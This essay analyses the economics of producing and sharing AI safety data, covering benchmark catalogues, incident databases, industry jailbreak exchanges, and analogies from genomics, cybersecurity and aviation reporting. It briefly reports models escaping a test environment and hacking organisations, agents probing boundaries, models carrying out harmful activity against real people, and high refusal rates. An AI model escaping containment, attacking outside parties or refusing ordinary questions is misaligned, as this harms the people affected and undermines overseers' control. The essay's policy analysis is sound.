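Universities and non-profit organisations alone produced 69 of the datasets, companies alone produced 30, and the two groups produced 45 jointly. Stanford University and the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a non-profit laboratory, each contributed to 15, Meta to 13 and Anthropic to nine. The authors came from 156 organisations, 101 of which contributed to only one dataset. In the simplest models of voluntary provision, only those with the most at stake contribute. The number of occasional contributors suggests that many had another motive, such as academic credit.

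The best-known gap is in languages. In the SafetyPrompts catalogue, 113 of the 144 datasets are only in English, ten are only in Chinese, and Arabic, Swedish, Hindi, Korean and French have one each. The other 16 combine English with at least one other language. One of these covers 106 languages, but its creators machine-translated the items from English. Translation can't add hazards that the English version never mentioned, such as a fraud that imitates a local mobile-payment service. Solanke found a higher share of English-only benchmarks, 165 out of 195.

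Recent collections for Southeast Asia and Africa show that people can fill such gaps when someone organises and pays for the work. Developers may have bought little of this data because they have few paying customers in these languages. A lack of customers would be a poor reason to leave the gap if the harm to users were large, but nobody has measured that harm.

Researchers responded much faster to AI agents. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) identified 40 benchmarks, published between April 2023 and March 2026, that test the safety of models able to use tools, run code or act in some other environment. A new kind of system offers more opportunities for a first paper than maintaining an old test does. Solanke classed 137 of the 195 benchmarks' GitHub repositories as stale. Some of these may be finished, since a correct set of questions need not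 change every year, but a stale repository is a problem when users report wrong answers and nobody corrects them.

Leading developers reported using only a small part of the open safety datasets available. Röttger and colleagues examined the publications that accompanied 29 highly ranked language models in July 2024. Thirteen reported results on at least one open safety dataset. Together they used 14 datasets, six of which appeared only once. The most popular were TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common falsehoods, and BBQ, which tests for social bias. Both date from 2022, although more than two-thirds of the catalogued datasets are newer. Developers may also have used datasets they did not mention.

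Arrow worried that a positive price would keep information from people who could use it. Most of these datasets cost nothing, so price does not explain why developers ignored them. Developers may have had trouble finding them or judging their quality, and some of the older ones rely on sentence completion, which is a poor test of a chatbot. Licences were another obstacle, since 15 datasets prohibited commercial use and another 15 had no licence. Companies could download these datasets, about a fifth of the catalogue, but were not clearly entitled to use them. Röttger and colleagues increased the supply of usable data with little effort by emailing the creators of the unlicensed datasets, at least five of whom added a licence.

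Sixteen of the 29 publications reported a quantitative safety test, and 11 of these used private data that the developer did not disclose, including three that used only such data. This may reflect large private holdings and a neglected public stock, but secrecy also protects test items from contamination, which is why MLCommons hides the official prompts for AILuminate. MLCommons runs the same secret test for many companies, whereas customers usually cannot tell from a developer's private test how a competitor would have scored.

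Solanke concludes that the field suffers from "fragmentation rather than scarcity". That seems right for short English test questions, which researchers have supplied in large numbers without much help from a market. The prediction that too little will be supplied fits better for other languages, maintenance and realistic conversations. People wrote about half the datasets in the SafetyPrompts catalogue by hand, and language models generated 21 of the 102 published since 2023. Very few record how ordinary users talk to chatbots. Companies that run chatbots have such records, but privacy limits what they can publish.

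### Training data and who pays for them

Companies have released some substantial datasets. In 2022, Anthropic published two broad datasets from attempts to provoke harmful behaviour, and Meta published one of constructive conversations and another for safety testing. Other researchers then built on these releases. The QHarm test set consists entirely of prompts from an Anthropic dataset, and BeaverTails also drew on Anthropic's data. Counting only the original datasets would therefore understate Anthropic's contribution.

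Nvidia released a set of 33,416 labelled exchanges between people and language models. Mindgard, which sells tests of AI systems, lists it among the free datasets in its commercial platform. Mindgard's customers pay for a service that selects, organises and runs the data. This supports Boldrin and Levine's point that a firm can earn money from something its competitors may copy. But the money goes to Mindgard, and not necessarily to Nvidia or the other producers of the data.

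Some of the largest open sets come from non-profits. Ai2 published WildJailbreak, with 262,000 safety training examples, and WildGuardMix, with 92,000 labelled examples for building filters. WildJailbreak has over five times as many items as the set of attack prompts that K2's developers paid people to write.

Those developers still had to write their own prompts, even though open collections were available. *LLM360 K2* explains that they wanted to cover more than 120 categories of harm, twice as many as in the classification they started from, including harms specific to particular regions and cultures. Six expert annotators wrote about the first 1,200 prompts.

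Someone still has to pay for data that are free to download. A university that employs a researcher, or a foundation that pays an annotator, subsidises the result in the sense used here, because the money does not come from selling data. For example, the European Research Council and an Italian government grant supported three of the four researchers who wrote the SafetyPrompts review. When a company releases data that its staff made for its own models, its shareholders and customers have paid the first-copy cost, and the public gets the data as a by-product.

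The list of authors shows only roughly how much of the supply depends on subsidy, because a company may finance a university project and a professor may work part-time for a company. But organisations that don't depend on chatbot sales for their income produced almost half the catalogue on their own and helped with much of the rest. This fits Arrow's expectation that governments and non-profits would have to finance a good deal of research.

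There are far fewer open datasets for training than for testing. Only six of the 144 datasets consist of good conversations collected specifically for training. Counting items gives a different impression, because a single training set can hold hundreds of thousands. These counts are therefore consistent with underprovision but do not establish it. A better test would compare what developers spend on private safety training data with what they release, but they seldom publish either figure.

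### Records of failures

The AI Incident Database held 6,173 reports by May 2026 (McGregor, 2026, *The Next 6,173 AI Incident Reports*). Its incident numbers reached 1618 at the end of July, so it has roughly four reports per incident. Booth (2026) wrote in TIME that reports of AI incidents rose 50 per cent a year from 2022 to 2024, and that there were more in the first ten months of 2025 than in all of 2024.

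These figures depend partly on how hard people looked. Atherton, who edits the database's roundups, noticed reports of manipulated media around Kosovo's election and decided to search local coverage for earlier cases. At least 15 of the 148 incidents added between May and July 2026 concern Kosovo, a country of under two million people. This suggests that the number of records depends heavily on editors' time, and that other small countries would have more incidents in the database if someone searched their newspapers as carefully. It is not evidence that AI does more harm in Kosovo than elsewhere.

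The public and specialists submit reports to the AI Incident Database, mainly from the press. MIT uses a language model to classify the incidents in these reports, which adds useful labels but no new failures. The OECD's AI incidents monitor finds cases automatically in news articles, so both it and the database are likely to miss failures that no journalist hears about. They also duplicate some work by processing the same stories, although comparing two independent classifications can reveal mistakes.

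In 2024 MITRE, an American non-profit that does research for the government, opened an incident-sharing scheme through which organisations can submit anonymised accounts of attacks on AI systems and other failures. The scheme can cover incidents that never make the news, but only if companies choose to report them, and outsiders cannot easily judge how many do.

The share of public reports that come from developers is also hard to establish, because a newspaper article may rest on a company's own statement. One incident in Atherton's list began when Google alleged that a criminal group had used its Gemini model to create fraudulent websites. Developers have less reason to hide misuse by criminals than a fault of their own. Public bodies can also find faults. Muncaster (2026), in *NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing*, reports that the UK's taxpayer-funded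 AI Security Institute found models from OpenAI and Anthropic engaging in "sustained, potentially harmful activity" against real people and organisations.

The incident database's finances are a fairly direct sign of free-riding. It had over 400,000 active users in 2025, yet McGregor was seeking sponsors to cover its rising costs. McGregor also found that a Google search for the database's web address returned a first page full of advertisements from companies that were paying Google to reach the users the database had attracted. McGregor doubts that philanthropy is suited to maintaining such a project and hopes that firms selling compliance services will support it.

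Failure records fit the prediction better than any other kind of safety data. Many people use the public collection, its maintainers struggle to fund it, and the organisations that know most about failures have no regular reason to contribute. Responsible companies would gain from better records. Bloomberg Government's *Tracking Corporate AI Threats Via Federal Database Gains Support* includes McGregor's argument that without good government statistics, people will blame even the most responsible company for harm that the least responsible one causes. But each company would benefit most if its competitors reported their failures and it did not have to report its own.

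### Exchange between companies

Since 2025, companies have announced several ways to exchange safety data or cooperate on safety. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, runs the most developed of these. A much larger group of technology organisations has proposed the Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE).

| Arrangement | What the companies announced | What they shared | Who can see it |
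|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier Model Forum agreement, March 2025 | Voluntary exchange about weaknesses, threats and dangerous capabilities | Collections of jailbreaks, security flaws and safety procedures, in undisclosed amounts | The six members |
| OpenAI and Anthropic joint evaluation, 2025 | Each tests the other's models | Access to models, and findings | Anyone can read the published findings |
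| SAFE, August 2026 | Confidential reports of security incidents and near misses | Nothing at the announcement, which was a draft for comment | Affected organisations would get notices, and everyone could get guidance |
| OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, September 2026 | Joint work on safety | OpenAI described no shared data | Not announced |

All members of the Frontier Model Forum had signed its agreement when it published *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*. Almost a year later, its *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities* confirmed that members had exchanged data and had used the agreement to develop evaluation datasets for prompts that could serve either legitimate research or an attack with biological or cyber weapons. The forum gave no figures, so an outsider cannot tell whether six companies contribute equally or one supplies nearly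 everything. A user comment, *The Frontier Model Forum exists in part to solve exactly this problem*, points out that the full agreement is not public, so it is unclear how members would enforce it.

The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) explains that members may use the information they receive for nine purposes, all concerned with safety or security. For example, a company could use a jailbreak shared by a rival to improve its filter or generate examples for safety training, but not to make its chatbot more entertaining. This restriction makes sharing less likely to help a rival win customers, though a company would find it hard to prove that a rival had broken the rule. The forum also warns that companies will share less if they fear penalties, lawsuits or competitive losses, and it built legal safeguards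 to comply with antitrust law.

The agreement covers the risks for which rivals have most reason to cooperate, such as biological weapons. Publishing jailbreaks for these risks would be dangerous, so it is sensible to share them only among members. The agreement's main defect is that xAI, the Chinese developers and university researchers are outside it, while attackers can use any chatbot. The forum plans to try sharing with other frontier developers and is considering arrangements with governments.

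Less dangerous jailbreaks do not appear to be in short supply, given the size of public collections such as JailbreakDB. The problem is that new jailbreaks do not quickly reach every developer they affect. The forum's exchange addresses this only for its members and only for the most serious risks.

The Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026) describes a neutral body that would gather information missing from public incident records. It would collect confidential reports, look for failures that recur across companies, and publish advice and reusable tests. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs told Muncaster that near misses would be the most valuable part, because nothing prompts a company to publish when an agent probes a boundary and fails to get through.

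Under the draft, members would have four business days to report an incident to the exchange and 30 days to publish a preliminary account, with exceptions for security and legal reasons. Cybersecurity Dive reports these deadlines and notes that OpenAI and Anthropic do not belong to the alliance behind the proposal. Hugging Face, which helped to draft it, has an obvious reason to want such reports, because it was one of several organisations that OpenAI's models had hacked after escaping from a test environment. Developers whose models cause incidents have more to lose from writing the reports, and a voluntary exchange without them would miss much of what they know.

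In September 2026, OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, said the company had been working with Anthropic and Google on safety for several weeks and did not need an antitrust waiver to do so (Claims Journal, *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety*, 2026). The other two companies did not immediately respond to the story. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* later reported that the three planned to launch a standards body without government oversight by the end of the year or early in 2027. Neither report is evidence that the supply of shared safety data has grown. Agreed standards could make safety data easier to compare, but a company can follow a standard without sharing its data.

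### Published test results

The joint evaluation in 2025 is a clearer example of rivals giving something up. OpenAI and Anthropic each ran its own safety tests on the other's already released models, after both relaxed some safeguards that would have interfered. They published the findings that August, including some that were unflattering to each side. In one set of OpenAI's tests for invented facts, Anthropic's models refused to answer up to 70 per cent of the questions, while OpenAI's reasoning models refused fewer but gave more wrong answers.

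Neither company had to hand over its test items for the exchange. Each learned how its models did on tests it had not written, and everyone else could read the results. We would not expect this from the prediction that companies hide embarrassing scores. But the exercise covered only two developers and a few models that were already on sale, so it did not show that either would let a competitor publish poor results about a model before release.

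Of the 29 model releases that Röttger and colleagues examined, 13 came with no quantitative safety results. One of the 13 was GPT-4o, then the highest-ranked model, although OpenAI published a safety report on it in August 2024, three months after launch. One would expect such omissions if customers cannot tell whether a developer that reports no results has bad ones. The survey is over two years old and would need repeating to show whether competition or regulation has since given developers more reason to publish results.

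Published scores can also be hard to use because, as Solanke found, benchmarks apply the same or similar names to quite different measurements. A refusal rate, for example, may be the share of harmful requests that a model refuses, where a high number is good, or the share of harmless requests that it refuses, where a high number is bad. A chatbot that refuses everything scores 100 per cent on both. The main shortage in evaluation results is therefore of scores from the same test on several companies' models, with enough detail for a buyer to know what the test measured.

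## Evidence from other kinds of shared data

Nobody has changed the rules for sharing AI safety data and measured the result, but something close to that experiment happened with data on human genes. One company restricted access to its data for up to two years, and the restrictions ended at different times for different genes. Cybersecurity and aviation have both used legal protection to get people to share, with very different results.

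### Genes released within a day

The Human Genome Project, a publicly funded effort to read all human DNA, began in 1990. David Haussler, whose institute put the first draft of the genome online, recalls in the UC Santa Cruz Genomics Institute's *The broken promise that undermines human genome research* that before the project, successful biomedical researchers held on to their data for as long as they could. From 1992, the project's American funders gave laboratories six months to deposit their data in public databases.

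In February 1996, the project's scientists and funders met in Bermuda and agreed to release data much faster. According to the U.S. Department of Energy's *Policies on Release of Human Genomic Sequence Data*, large sequencing centres would put all their human sequence in the public domain, submit finished sequence immediately, and release unfinished stretches as soon as possible, which some centres would do automatically every day. Guyer's *Statement on the Rapid Release of Genomic DNA Sequence* gives a target of 24 hours for releasing unfinished stretches of one to two thousand DNA letters. The participants wanted to encourage research and to stop publicly funded centres from gaining a privileged position in exploiting the data.

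Maxson Jones, Ankeny and Cook-Deegan (2018), in *The Bermuda Triangle*, trace daily release to biologists who studied a nematode worm and shared early results to catch errors and coordinate their work. They also stress the power of the funders, the US National Institutes of Health and the Wellcome Trust, a British charity, which together paid for 90 per cent of the project's human sequencing. Centres that held data back could expect it to hurt their next grant application. Germany, Japan and France had policies on publicly funded research that conflicted with daily release, and had to make exceptions to stay in the project.

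A second meeting in 1997 dealt with duplicated work. A centre could reserve a region of the genome for up to a year, but its total reservations were limited to about three times what it had released in the previous year. A centre that had released 10 million letters could reserve about 30 million. Releasing data earned a centre the right to do more work without competition, which matters a lot to scientists who want to be first. AI researchers have no register of reserved work, so two groups can each spend a year writing a test of medical advice in Swahili without knowing about each other.

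Grants had already covered the first-copy cost of the data, so the Bermuda rules did not have to solve Arrow's problem of how to charge for information. A foundation that pays for safety training sets could impose similar rules on the universities it funds. But no funder pays for close to 90 per cent of AI safety data, and these rules would not apply to data that developers produce with their own money. Cook-Deegan (2017) notes that even in genetics, daily release without restrictions later had to adapt to constraints on the data.

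### What Celera's restrictions cost

Celera, a private company, set out in 1998 to sequence the human genome within three years. It published a draft in 2001 and then stopped, while the public project continued and by 2003 had also sequenced all of Celera's genes. Celera controlled the use of each gene by contract until the public project sequenced it. Anyone could view the data for free after agreeing not to redistribute or commercialise them, and academics could use them for non-commercial research. Drug companies reportedly paid $5 million to $15 million a year for access, and any firm that wanted to sell a product based on a Celera gene had to negotiate a licence.

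*Intellectual Property Rights and Innovation* (Williams, 2010) used this episode to measure how restrictions on existing data affect later research. Celera had controlled 1,682 of the 27,882 known genes for some time. The simplest comparison is with other genes first sequenced in 2001.

| | Celera genes | Other genes sequenced in 2001 |
|---|---|---|
| Scientific papers per gene, 2001–2009 | 1.24 | 2.12 |
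| Genes with at least a tentative link to a trait or disease | 40% | 56% |
| Genes used in a diagnostic test by 2009 | 3.0% | 5.4% |

This comparison exaggerates the harm. The public project had targeted genes of known medical value first, such as the one for Huntington's disease, so Celera's genes were less promising on average. When Williams controlled for the number of papers published on each gene before 2001, the gap in later papers shrank from 0.88 to 0.33 per gene, and the gap in diagnostic tests shrank from 2.3 to 1.4 percentage points.

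Two further tests guard against the possibility that Celera's genes were less promising to begin with. In the first, Williams followed the same genes over time and found that a gene attracted about 0.11 fewer papers a year while Celera controlled it, compared with an average of 0.24 papers a year for all genes. The second compared the 1,047 Celera genes that the public project re-sequenced in 2002 with the 635 it re-sequenced in 2003. Earlier interest in a gene did not predict the year in which it was re-sequenced. Both groups soon attracted similar numbers of papers each year, but scientists continued to know less about the genes that became public later. The results are consistent with an extra year of restriction causing the permanent loss of a year's research.

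Overall, Williams estimates the reduction in later research and product development at 20 to 30 per cent. Some of the missing research may have moved to other genes, in which case the loss to science as a whole was smaller.

The estimate also takes the existence of Celera's data as given. After Celera announced its plan, the public project moved its completion date from 2005 to 2003, and many observers thought competition was the reason. If Celera would not have entered without the prospect of selling data, its restrictions may have sped up the whole field by more than they slowed research on 1,682 genes. Williams did not try to measure this. The five-developer example has the same trade-off, since a surprise release produces the largest gain but cannot be repeated.

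Celera's sales also suggest that buyers will pay for lead time. Its customers knew that everything they were buying would be free within two years, but Craig Venter, who led the company, said "they didn't want to wait for it." A seller of safety training data might likewise charge for a head start, as long as buyers agree not to pass copies on.

Academics paid nothing to use Celera's data for non-commercial research, but they still faced obstacles. One scientist told Williams she was unsure whether the contract let her share the data with her own graduate students. Companies had a more serious difficulty, Arrow's paradox in reverse. To get a licence, a firm with an idea for a diagnostic test had to describe it to Celera, which developed gene-based products itself and could have copied the idea. A start-up that wanted to use a large developer's attack records to build a new kind of filter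 would be in the same position.

### Why gene patents did less harm

Sampat and Williams (2019), in *How Do Patents Affect Follow-On Innovation?*, studied gene patents, a different restriction on the same kind of information. They matched the gene sequences claimed in successful and unsuccessful US patent applications to later research and commercial investment. Patented genes had looked more valuable even before they were patented, so simply comparing them with unpatented genes would again mislead, this time by making patents look harmless or even helpful. They therefore compared genes in granted applications with genes in rejected ones. They also used the fact that some patent examiners approve more applications than others, which makes the outcome partly a matter of luck. By both methods, any average effect of gene patents on later innovation was too small to matter.

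The most likely explanation is that a patent restricts how people may use information but does not hide it. A patent application publishes the sequence, so scientists can read it without signing anything. Many academics ignore patents, and patent holders seldom sue them. But anyone who wanted Celera's data had to accept its terms first, which made even permitted uses feel risky. The two studies also cover different genes and periods, so this explanation is plausible but not proven.

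If this is right, conditions of access deserve more attention than ownership. A company could keep the copyright in a safety training set and do little harm if anyone could download the set and knew what they were allowed to do with it. Application forms, bans on commercial use and missing licences are more like the restrictions in Celera's contract.

The comparison with genes works well for training examples, practice items and test scores, because many people can build on them and releasing them seldom hurts anyone. Williams's 20 to 30 per cent is not a forecast even for these data, because a gene sequence stays correct forever and has no substitute, while a developer that cannot get one set of labelled answers can often use another. The comparison fails for hidden test items and working jailbreaks because, unlike gene sequences, they become less informative when too many people have read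 them.

### Two models of cybersecurity sharing

Information about cyberattacks is more like a jailbreak, because it goes out of date and can help attackers. Since 1998, the US government has encouraged each major industry to set up an Information Sharing and Analysis Center (ISAC), through which companies tell each other about attacks and defences. Economists soon asked whether companies would use the ISACs.

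*Sharing Information on Computer Systems Security* (Gordon, Loeb and Lucyshyn, 2003) models two firms that each spend money to make a breach less likely. In the simplest version, information from a partner is a perfect substitute for a firm's own spending. Suppose two banks would each spend $10 million alone, and an agreement requires each to share half of its security information. Each then spends about $6.7 million and gets the equivalent of another $3.3 million from its partner. Both are as secure as before, and each saves about $3.3 million.

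Now suppose the first bank breaks the agreement while the second keeps to it. The second has to spend the full $10 million again. Half of that spending benefits the first bank, which then needs to spend only $5 million, $1.7 million less than when both share. The second bank has the same incentive to withhold, so if firms are free to choose, neither shares anything. Gordon and colleagues deliberately left out any benefit from a rival's misfortune, so fear of competitors plays no part in this result. A firm withholds because a partner that learns less spends more, and the firm benefits from that spending.

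Sharing can also improve security, when each firm's information does something the other's own spending does not. In another of their examples, a firm that spends x and receives information worth y has a probability of a breach of

1 / ((x + 1)(y + 1))

If a breach costs $100 million and x and y are in millions of dollars, a firm acting alone spends $9 million and has a 10 per cent risk of a breach. If both firms share everything, each spends only about $3.6 million and the risk falls to 4.6 per cent. Spending $4.8 million each would be best for the two firms together and would reduce the risk to 2.9 per cent. In a third example, sharing leads a firm to cut its spending so much that its risk rises slightly, from 0.185 to 0.194 per cent, although the firm still saves money overall.

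Gordon and colleagues suggest a payment scheme to make the firms choose the best outcome. The sharing organisation would pay each firm a fixed sum equal to its partner's expected loss at that outcome, which is $2.9 million in the example, and charge it the whole $100 million if the partner suffered a breach. The payments would balance on average. But the organisation would need to verify every loss and know how spending affects each firm's risk, and few companies would accept a $100 million charge for another firm's breach.

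Gal-Or and Ghose (2005) reach a more hopeful conclusion in *The Economic Incentives for Sharing Security Information* by including customers in their model. Two firms decide how much to spend on security and how much information to share, and then set prices. A firm that shares may lose customers if the information leaks. Its sharing also reassures the other firm's customers, which increases demand for that firm's product. The other firm then raises its prices, which allows the first firm to charge more too. In this model, more sharing or spending by one firm encourages the other to do more of both.

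In Gal-Or and Ghose's model, firms have a stronger incentive to share information when their products are close substitutes, because they then have more to gain from avoiding a price war. In Tsoy and Konstantinov's model of data swaps, the incentive is weaker when the products are close substitutes, because shared data lower the rival's costs. The incentive also weakens in Gal-Or and Ghose's model when shared information reduces the cost of each unit sold.

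Firms still share too little. Suppose the harm from leaks rises with the square of how much a firm reveals, and a firm's sales respond half as strongly to its rival's price as to its own. Gal-Or and Ghose's formulas then imply that, for a given level of spending, firms share at most a quarter of what would be best for society. A body that coordinated sharing to maximise the industry's profits would do better than firms acting separately, provided it did not also help them fix prices.

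All this depends on customers noticing that firms share and valuing it. If they don't, no firm in the model shares anything. A bank buying security software may well ask whether the supplier belongs to an ISAC, but someone choosing a chatbot to help with homework is unlikely to know which developers exchange jailbreaks. For most AI products, it is therefore safer to rely on Gordon and colleagues' pessimistic result.

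### Who shares threat data

The early record was poor. In a 2002 survey that Gordon and colleagues cite, about 48 per cent of respondents said their company notified nobody after a security incident, and fewer than 10 per cent said it notified an ISAC. InfraGard, a partnership between the FBI and businesses, grew from 277 members in October 2000 to over 6,700 in early 2003, but membership was a misleading measure of success because a company can join to receive information without sharing any.

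Some companies had reason to distrust the organisations that collected reports. Gal-Or and Ghose describe a security firm that cut ties with the government-backed CERT Coordination Center in 2003 after accusing it of passing details of unfixed flaws to third parties. In another case, a hacker intercepted CERT's documents about a serious flaw in Sun Microsystems software and posted the details to a public mailing list.

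Congress tried to remove the legal obstacles with the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015. The act shields companies from lawsuits and antitrust law when they share threat data in the approved way, and it exempts the data from freedom-of-information requests. The government also set up Automated Indicator Sharing, a free service that lets computers exchange signs of an attack, such as the internet addresses that attackers use, within minutes.

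The Department of Homeland Security runs the service, and its inspector general found in 2020 that few participants contributed anything and that this was one reason the information was not very useful. In 2024, the inspector general reported that the number of indicators shared had fallen by 93 per cent between 2020 and 2022. Officials blamed much of the fall on one federal agency that had stopped contributing because of security concerns. The fall is weak evidence that companies had lost interest, but it shows how heavily the service had come to depend on one of its many members.

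The law's protection has also proved unreliable. Congress wrote it to expire after ten years, and it lapsed at the end of September 2025. Congress revived it that November, but for less than three months. A company deciding whether to spend two years building a data-sharing system cannot rely on protection that short.

Even permanent protection from lawsuits would leave a company with little to gain from contributing. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Legislation to Facilitate Cybersecurity Information Sharing*, companies notify each other in the hope that wider sharing will improve security. A company can benefit from that improvement without sharing anything itself, and if it shares nothing, it doesn't need the protection. Of the three cases, this is the closest to an exchange of jailbreaks between AI developers. Removing the legal risk makes such an exchange possible,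 but developers still need a reason to contribute their best jailbreaks.

### How pilots came to report their mistakes

In December 1974, a TWA airliner approaching Washington hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. The crew had misunderstood an instruction about when they could descend. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake on the same approach and narrowly missed the mountain. United had warned its own pilots, but there was no system for warning other airlines' pilots.

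The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) responded by inviting pilots to report such events. Many were reluctant to confess mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences, so in 1976 NASA took over collecting the reports. NASA has no power to punish pilots. The FAA pays for the programme, called the Aviation Safety Reporting System. Pilots, air traffic controllers, cabin crew and mechanics send in accounts of what went wrong, and NASA's analysts may phone them for more detail. The analysts then remove identifying information before adding an account to a public database, and send the reporter a dated receipt.

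NASA doesn't pay pilots for reports, but the receipt can protect them from FAA penalties. The FAA will not fine a pilot or suspend their licence for an inadvertent violation if the pilot reported it to NASA within ten days and has had no other violation in the previous five years. The protection does not cover accidents or crimes. Suppose a pilot who has strayed from an assigned altitude thinks there is a 5 per cent chance of a suspension that would cost $20,000 in lost pay. A report that takes half an hour to write is worth $1,000 to that pilot, even if they care nothing about other people's safety.

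Reporting a mistake removes a penalty that a pilot could still face by staying silent. The cybersecurity law gives companies no such incentive, because it only protects them from the consequences of sharing, which they can also avoid by not sharing.

The system has received over two million reports since 1976 and receives around 100,000 in a normal year. NASA warns that these reports cannot show how common a problem is. If 800 pilots report landing on the wrong runway, it has happened roughly 800 times or more, allowing for duplicate reports, but nobody knows how many other pilots did the same and did not report it. The waiver probably adds another bias, because pilots have more reason to report mistakes that a controller or radar record may already have revealed than mistakes only they could have noticed. A rise in reports may reflect more mistakes, better detection or a successful publicity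 campaign. The reports are most useful for discovering that a type of failure exists and how it came about.

This approach suits near misses with AI agents well, because other developers most need an account of how the failure happened, and existing AI incident databases rarely receive reports of failures that did no harm. But three differences would make it harder to copy. First, an engineer who notices that an agent almost deleted a customer's records faces no licence suspension, so a regulator has no personal penalty to waive and would have to offer the company something instead, such as a lower fine. Second, records of the incident usually belong to the company, and an employee who shares them outside it could lose their job. Third, it is easy to keep one pilot among hundreds of thousands anonymous but difficult to do the same for one of half a dozen leading developers, because a description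 of an unusual agent may identify its developer.

Because pilots are on board the aircraft, they also have a personal stake in safety that AI developers may lack. An engineer whose chatbot nearly helped a fraudster loses nothing if the next attempt succeeds.

### Which obstacles went away

| Case | Obstacle removed | Obstacle that remained | Most similar safety data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bermuda rules | Price, and scientists' wish to hold on to their data | Companies outside the project could still restrict theirs | Training sets and practice items that public funders pay for |
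| End of Celera's restrictions | Price and licence terms | A company that expected this might not have produced the data | Company datasets with restrictive licences |
| Cybersecurity law of 2015 | Legal exposure, while the law was in force | Free-riding and competitive fear | Jailbreaks exchanged between developers |
| Aviation reporting | Legal exposure, for individuals who report | Biased selection of reports | Near misses |

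None of these cases removed competitive fear among companies that had paid for their own data. The genome centres were spending public money, and Celera's data became free because someone else paid to produce them again. Pilots report as individuals, and the public database does not name their airlines. Legal protection like aviation's is therefore more promising for near misses, which developers hide mainly because they fear lawsuits and embarrassment, than for training data that make one company's chatbot better than another's.

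## Subsidies and their alternatives

NASA doesn't pay for its reports, which people file in return for a legal waiver, but nobody will label 100,000 training examples on those terms. Arrow concluded that optimal investment in invention requires funding from "the government or some other agency not governed by profit-and-loss criteria". Universities, governments and private individuals already did most basic research, and Arrow expected companies to neglect it more than other research. The results of basic research are useful mainly as an input to further research, so a company that pays for them can profit only by keeping them from others, which slows other researchers' work. The same problem applies to a labelled collection of failures that helps researchers work out why safeguards break, because most of its value comes from later studies by other people.

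Arrow noted that a non-profit funder still has to decide how much to spend and how to get value for it. In principle, it should spend until another dollar on invention benefits society no more than a dollar spent elsewhere. Nobody can calculate this in advance, so Arrow thought the best a funder could probably do was look at past returns and spend more whenever they exceeded the general rate of return. He cited a study of hybrid corn as an encouraging sign that economists can measure such returns. The returns on a test set are harder to measure, because nobody can count the frauds it prevented the way a farmer can weigh a harvest.

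A foundation that judges by its average past return can also spend too much. Suppose a foundation in the five-developer example has paid for 1,225 thousand test cases, almost twice the optimum. The last thousand cases cost $1 million and added only about $0.7 million to the developers' gains. The average return is still 43 per cent, because the developers gain $1.75 billion in total from cases that cost $1.225 billion.

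Arrow looked at how to get value for money in military research, where the government covers a contractor's costs and adds a fixed fee. This gives the contractor little reason to economise, but Arrow saw some justification for it. A contractor that does poor work may not get another contract. Researchers, like doctors, sell their best judgement more than a particular result. Paying only for success would also expose them to a risk that they can't fully insure against. Arrow suggested making part of the payment depend on success, and giving contracts to talented individuals, who would use rented equipment, as well as to firms. A funder could similarly give a contract to a hobbyist who is good at finding jailbreaks and pay for the computing.

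### Demsetz's objection

Demsetz (1969), in *Information and Efficiency*, replied that Arrow had compared a real market with an ideal. He argued that the relevant choice is between real institutions, so nobody can tell from the market alone whether government funding would be an improvement. The Fraser Institute's *The Nirvana Approach*, which quotes the article at length, compares Arrow to a skating judge who watches only the first contestant and gives the prize to the second.

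Demsetz also disputed Arrow's claim that markets invest too little in risky projects because people cannot insure against every outcome. Such insurance may be missing because setting it up would cost more than it is worth. Mining companies leave some iron ore in the ground for the same reason, and this isn't considered inefficient. Demsetz added that officials also dislike risk, especially the risk of losing an election. Arrow had partly anticipated this point, citing the economist Charles Hitch's argument that governments are biased against risky inventions.

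The five-developer example shows how real institutions might be compared. Without intervention, the developers buy 25 thousand cases and have a joint net gain of $225 million. Suppose a government agency instead buys 625 thousand cases and gives them away, and that each dollar of tax costs the economy an extra 25 cents by discouraging work and investment. The total cost is $781 million. The net gain is $469 million if all the cases are good, about twice the market's, but only $103 million if half of them are useless. The agency does better than the market only if at least 65 per cent of the cases it buys are good.

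Arrow's argument about copying survives Demsetz's objection better than Arrow's argument about risk. The 600,000 cases that the market fails to provide would cost $600 million and bring the developers $1 billion, so they are worth producing, unlike ore that costs too much to mine. Nobody buys them because no developer can charge the others for using them. Demsetz could answer that reaching an agreement also costs money, and that if it cost more than the $400 million net gain, doing nothing would be efficient. Five companies could surely reach an agreement for less. The 400,000 users of the AI Incident Database probably couldn't if each had only a few dollars at stake.

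### An 80 per cent subsidy

A developer buying test cases in its own interest stops when the marginal benefit to itself, 5/√X, equals what it pays for another thousand cases. If a funder pays a fraction s of the $1 million cost, the developer stops when

5/√X = 1 − s

At the optimum of 625 thousand cases, 5/√X is 0.2, so the subsidy has to be 80 per cent. The cases cost $625 million, of which the funder pays $500 million. Only $20 million of the subsidy goes towards the 25 thousand cases the developers would have bought anyway.

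The right subsidy rate is one minus the buyer's share of the total benefit. If five developers benefit equally, each buyer gets a fifth of the benefit, so the funder should pay four-fifths of the cost. The funder must also require developers to release the cases. If developers kept the cases private, each would buy 625,000 for itself. Together these purchases would cost $3.1 billion, mostly the funder's money, for a gain of $1.25 billion.

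To set the rate, the funder therefore has to know who benefits and by how much. The table shows what happens if the funder pays 80 per cent when those facts are different.

| Who benefits | Best subsidy rate | Net gain with no subsidy ($ million) | Net gain at 80% | Net gain at the best rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five equal developers | 80% | 225 | 625 | 625 |
| Five equal developers, and the public as much as any one of them | 83% | 275 | 875 | 900 |
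| Two equal developers | 50% | 75 | −125 | 100 |
| One developer with 84% of the benefit, four with 4% each | 16% | 609 | −5,775 | 625 |

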